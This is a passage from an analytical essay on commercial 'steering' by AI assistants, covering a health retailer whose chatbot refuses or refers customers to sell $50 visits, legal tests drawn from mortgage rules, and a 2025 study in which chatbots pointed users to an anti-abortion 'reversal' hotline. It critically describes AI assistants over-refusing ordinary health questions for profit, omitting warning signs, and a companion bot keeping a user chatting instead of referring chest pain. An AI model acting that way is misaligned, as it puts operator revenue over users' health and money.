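To test whether revenue affects refusals, the retailer has to remove the fee and also replace the system prompt with one that a company with no clinic would have written. If it cut only the fee, its assistant might refuse exactly as often as before. That wouldn't show that revenue had no influence, because someone could have written the original prompt to sell visits.

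Two of OpenAI's examples show what answering more can mean. In one, an operator has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The approved reply gives the distance in kilometres and includes a note that the model can't answer in miles. OpenAI rejects a bare refusal as unhelpful and kilometres without an explanation as misleading. In the other, a user says they might kill themselves. OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and goes on to name a suicide helpline. The referrals are appropriate, but the reply offers the user nothing else.

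The mortgage rule includes a version of the test about options. The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* describes a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects a broker from an accusation of steering. In LegalFix's text, those steps involve offering the borrower a choice of loans that meet certain conditions. A health assistant could similarly list other clinics, but the list should also include staying at home when that is reasonable. The options also have to be usable. The law professor Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" for deliberate efforts to make an action harder so that fewer people take it, and hiding a nurse line three menus deep would qualify.

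A routine paid appointment is often too slow for a serious problem and unnecessary for a minor one. A customer with swollen lips needs an ambulance, and one with a mild rash may need only a tube of cream, but a retailer whose only product is a $50 video visit has a financial reason to refer both of them to it.

The payment test applies mainly to subscriptions. A customer who pays for a video visit gets a clinician, who can do things the assistant can't, so the refusal may still be justified on safety grounds. But when xAI charged for Grok's image tools, subscribers got the same software that the company had withheld from everyone else.

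### Four hard cases

Suppose the retailer owns the only clinic in a remote town. A customer describes a painful rash that has been spreading for two days. The assistant lists the emergency signs, explains that it can't examine the skin and offers an appointment. This is not steering, because an assistant run by a charity would send the customer to the same place and the urgency of the advice is about right. The assistant should still mention a free nurse line if there is one. But customers with nowhere else to go are the easiest to sell a needless visit to. If the retailer's assistant also began refusing questions about mild rashes, the lack of other clinics would not excuse those refusals. The auditor should look most closely at whether the assistant could have answered more of the customer's question.

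Licensing law can require a refusal that is also profitable. If a state forbids chatbots to diagnose, a company with no clinic has to refuse too, and the retailer is entitled to profit from obeying the law. But it is hard to work out how much the law forbids. A ban on diagnosis would not normally stop the assistant from passing on a public list of warning signs, so a retailer that withheld the list would be refusing more than it had to. Its lawyers might honestly advise caution when the statute is vague, as New York's bill is about "substantive" advice. One way to test whether caution explains the refusal is to compare the retailer with companies that face the same statute but sell no medical care. If they all give the warning signs and the retailer doesn't, legal caution is a poor explanation.

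The example of the alcohol lobby suggests a problem that the tests would miss. If telehealth companies had lobbied for the law to sell more visits, each refusal would be compulsory and each operator could truthfully say so, but the customer would still be paying for somebody's commercial plan. The fault would lie in how the law came about, and the tests cover only replies.

An operator can also gain by never referring anyone. A companion app might earn advertising revenue for every minute of conversation. When a user describes weeks of chest pain, the character responds with sympathy and keeps chatting. Several of the tests don't apply because there is no refusal and no destination, and asking whether the chatbot could have answered more would mislead the auditor, because the user needs a referral. The reply clearly fails the test of urgency. The question about revenue also works if the auditor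 reverses it and asks whether the reply would be the same if keeping the user earned nothing. The definition of steering should cover this case, because an operator shapes a referral when it suppresses one. The second premise of the argument should likewise say that the operator gains if the user does what the reply encourages, including staying in the conversation.

The last case is real, though no operator is known to have earned anything from it. Campaign for Accountability tested ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity in August 2025 for *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025). It asked each service, "Can I reverse the effects of an abortion pill?" and "Can I change my mind after taking mifepristone?" Mifepristone is the first of two drugs in a medication abortion.

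Seven of the ten replies gave the number of a hotline run by Heartbeat International, an anti-abortion organisation, and five of those gave no other number. The hotline promotes taking the hormone progesterone to "reverse" the first drug. In its reply, Google said callers could reach a healthcare professional in their area but didn't mention who ran the line. Meta AI attributed the number to an organisation that doesn't exist.

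Taking progesterone to reverse a medication abortion is unproven. A 2023 review, based mostly on poor-quality data, found that pregnancies treated with progesterone were not significantly more likely to continue than those exposed to mifepristone alone. Researchers stopped a 2020 trial after three participants bled so heavily that they needed an ambulance. Early data from that trial suggest that not taking the second abortion drug may raise the risk of bleeding, whether or not the woman takes progesterone. Medical bodies advise women who change their minds to call whoever prescribed the pills.

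Ten replies are too few to estimate how often chatbots do this, and Campaign for Accountability is an advocacy group that opposes the hotline. The researchers used free versions without logging in, and those services have since changed. The recorded replies still do badly on two of the tests. Half gave no other number, and only one of the ten mentioned that many pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone, from which the user could have learned that she might not need the treatment.

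Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal* (2025) described the chatbots as "steering" users to the hotline. That is not steering in the sense used here, because Campaign for Accountability does not allege that anyone paid the companies. The group attributes the referrals to the large number of web pages promoting the treatment, which it estimates more than 500 anti-abortion pregnancy centres advertise. The explanation is plausible, but the test did not check it, for example by tracing which pages each reply drew on.

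Salon (2026) reports a later, similar finding by the news site openDemocracy that chatbots were nudging pregnant women towards anti-abortion resources. The newsletter *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* quotes openDemocracy's explanation that medical institutions have less money and less reason to tailor their websites to algorithms. Businesses can also tailor their websites to algorithms, and Talkspace already has staff working to get the company mentioned in chatbots' answers. A regulator who looked only for payments to the operator would miss these referrals, which can be as harmful as paid ones.

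### Motive or effect

A good referral can come from a bad motive. Suppose a retailer orders its assistant to send everyone with a rash to its clinic, only to sell visits. As in the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 customers are ill. An assistant that asked about warning signs would send 100 customers to a clinic, 8 of whom are ill. Under the order, the assistant also sends the other 900, 2 of whom are ill. How many customers the retailer has steered depends on the standard used to define steering.

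| Standard | Customers steered |
|---|---|
| The operator had a bad motive | 1,000 |
| The visit was needless | 990 |
| Revenue changed the advice to go | 900 |
| Revenue changed the advice and the visit was needless | 898 |

Susser and colleagues would first consider the operator's motive. They argue that hidden influence is manipulation only if someone intends it, because people expect accidents to shape their choices but don't expect other people to interfere. A standard based on motive also protects honest operators, such as a company whose model sends many healthy people to a doctor because it is overcautious for technical reasons and not because the company is trying to profit from them.

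Motive might even explain why the 8 ill customers who would have been sent anyway could have a complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people think manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the person manipulated. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that whenever manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some independent right. On Gibert's view, these customers could have a complaint even though they benefited, but they would have to name the right that the retailer infringed.

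The drawback of judging by motive is that nobody may be able to identify it. Several people may have written the system prompt for different reasons, and some of the work may involve no human judgment. Suppose the retailer's software tries 20 versions of a reply and keeps the one that sells the most visits. That version leaves out the emergency signs, though nobody at the retailer wanted it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm and several ways of dealing with it, including tracing the fault to designers who didn't take enough care. The philosopher Marcia Baron similarly argues that manipulation requires only trying to get someone to do something and being reckless about the means.

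Effect is easier to observe than intent, and it matters most to the customer, who loses $50 on a needless visit whatever the retailer intended. But a standard based on effect alone would also count as steered the 92 healthy customers who answered yes to the question about warning signs. A careful nurse would have referred them too, so including them would make the term less useful.

Proving manipulation requires proving both what the manipulator intended and that the manipulation worked, which is often impossible. Susser and colleagues offer regulators a partial solution by concentrating on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could act against the retailer's order on that basis without identifying any customer who had been misled.

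The words "based on the fact that" in the mortgage rule suggest another approach, which is to ask what caused the reply. Revenue influenced the advice if the assistant would have advised differently had the visit earned nothing, whether that influence came through a manager's order or through software that nobody checked. Under this standard, which best fits the definition of steering, 900 customers were steered. They include the 2 who were ill, even though the visit helped them. From what those 2 had told the assistant, their chance of illness was about 0.22%, well under the 1% at which a visit is worthwhile, so different advice was in their interest at the time.

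The approach is hard to apply to a single reply, because language models can give different answers to the same message. An auditor would have to compare many replies with and without the instruction. This would show how many customers the retailer had steered, but often not which ones, so a customer who wanted a refund might have to rely on evidence about the whole group.

Motive and effect become relevant again when a regulator chooses a remedy. A retailer that ordered needless referrals deserves a heavier penalty than one that failed to check its software. Refunds should go to the customers who were harmed, here the 898 who paid for needless visits that honest advice would have spared them. Under a 2013 rule from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a mortgage broker cannot be paid for steering a borrower to buy required title insurance from an affiliated company. A regulator can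 therefore act on the broker's financial incentive without first proving what the broker intended or what the borrower lost.
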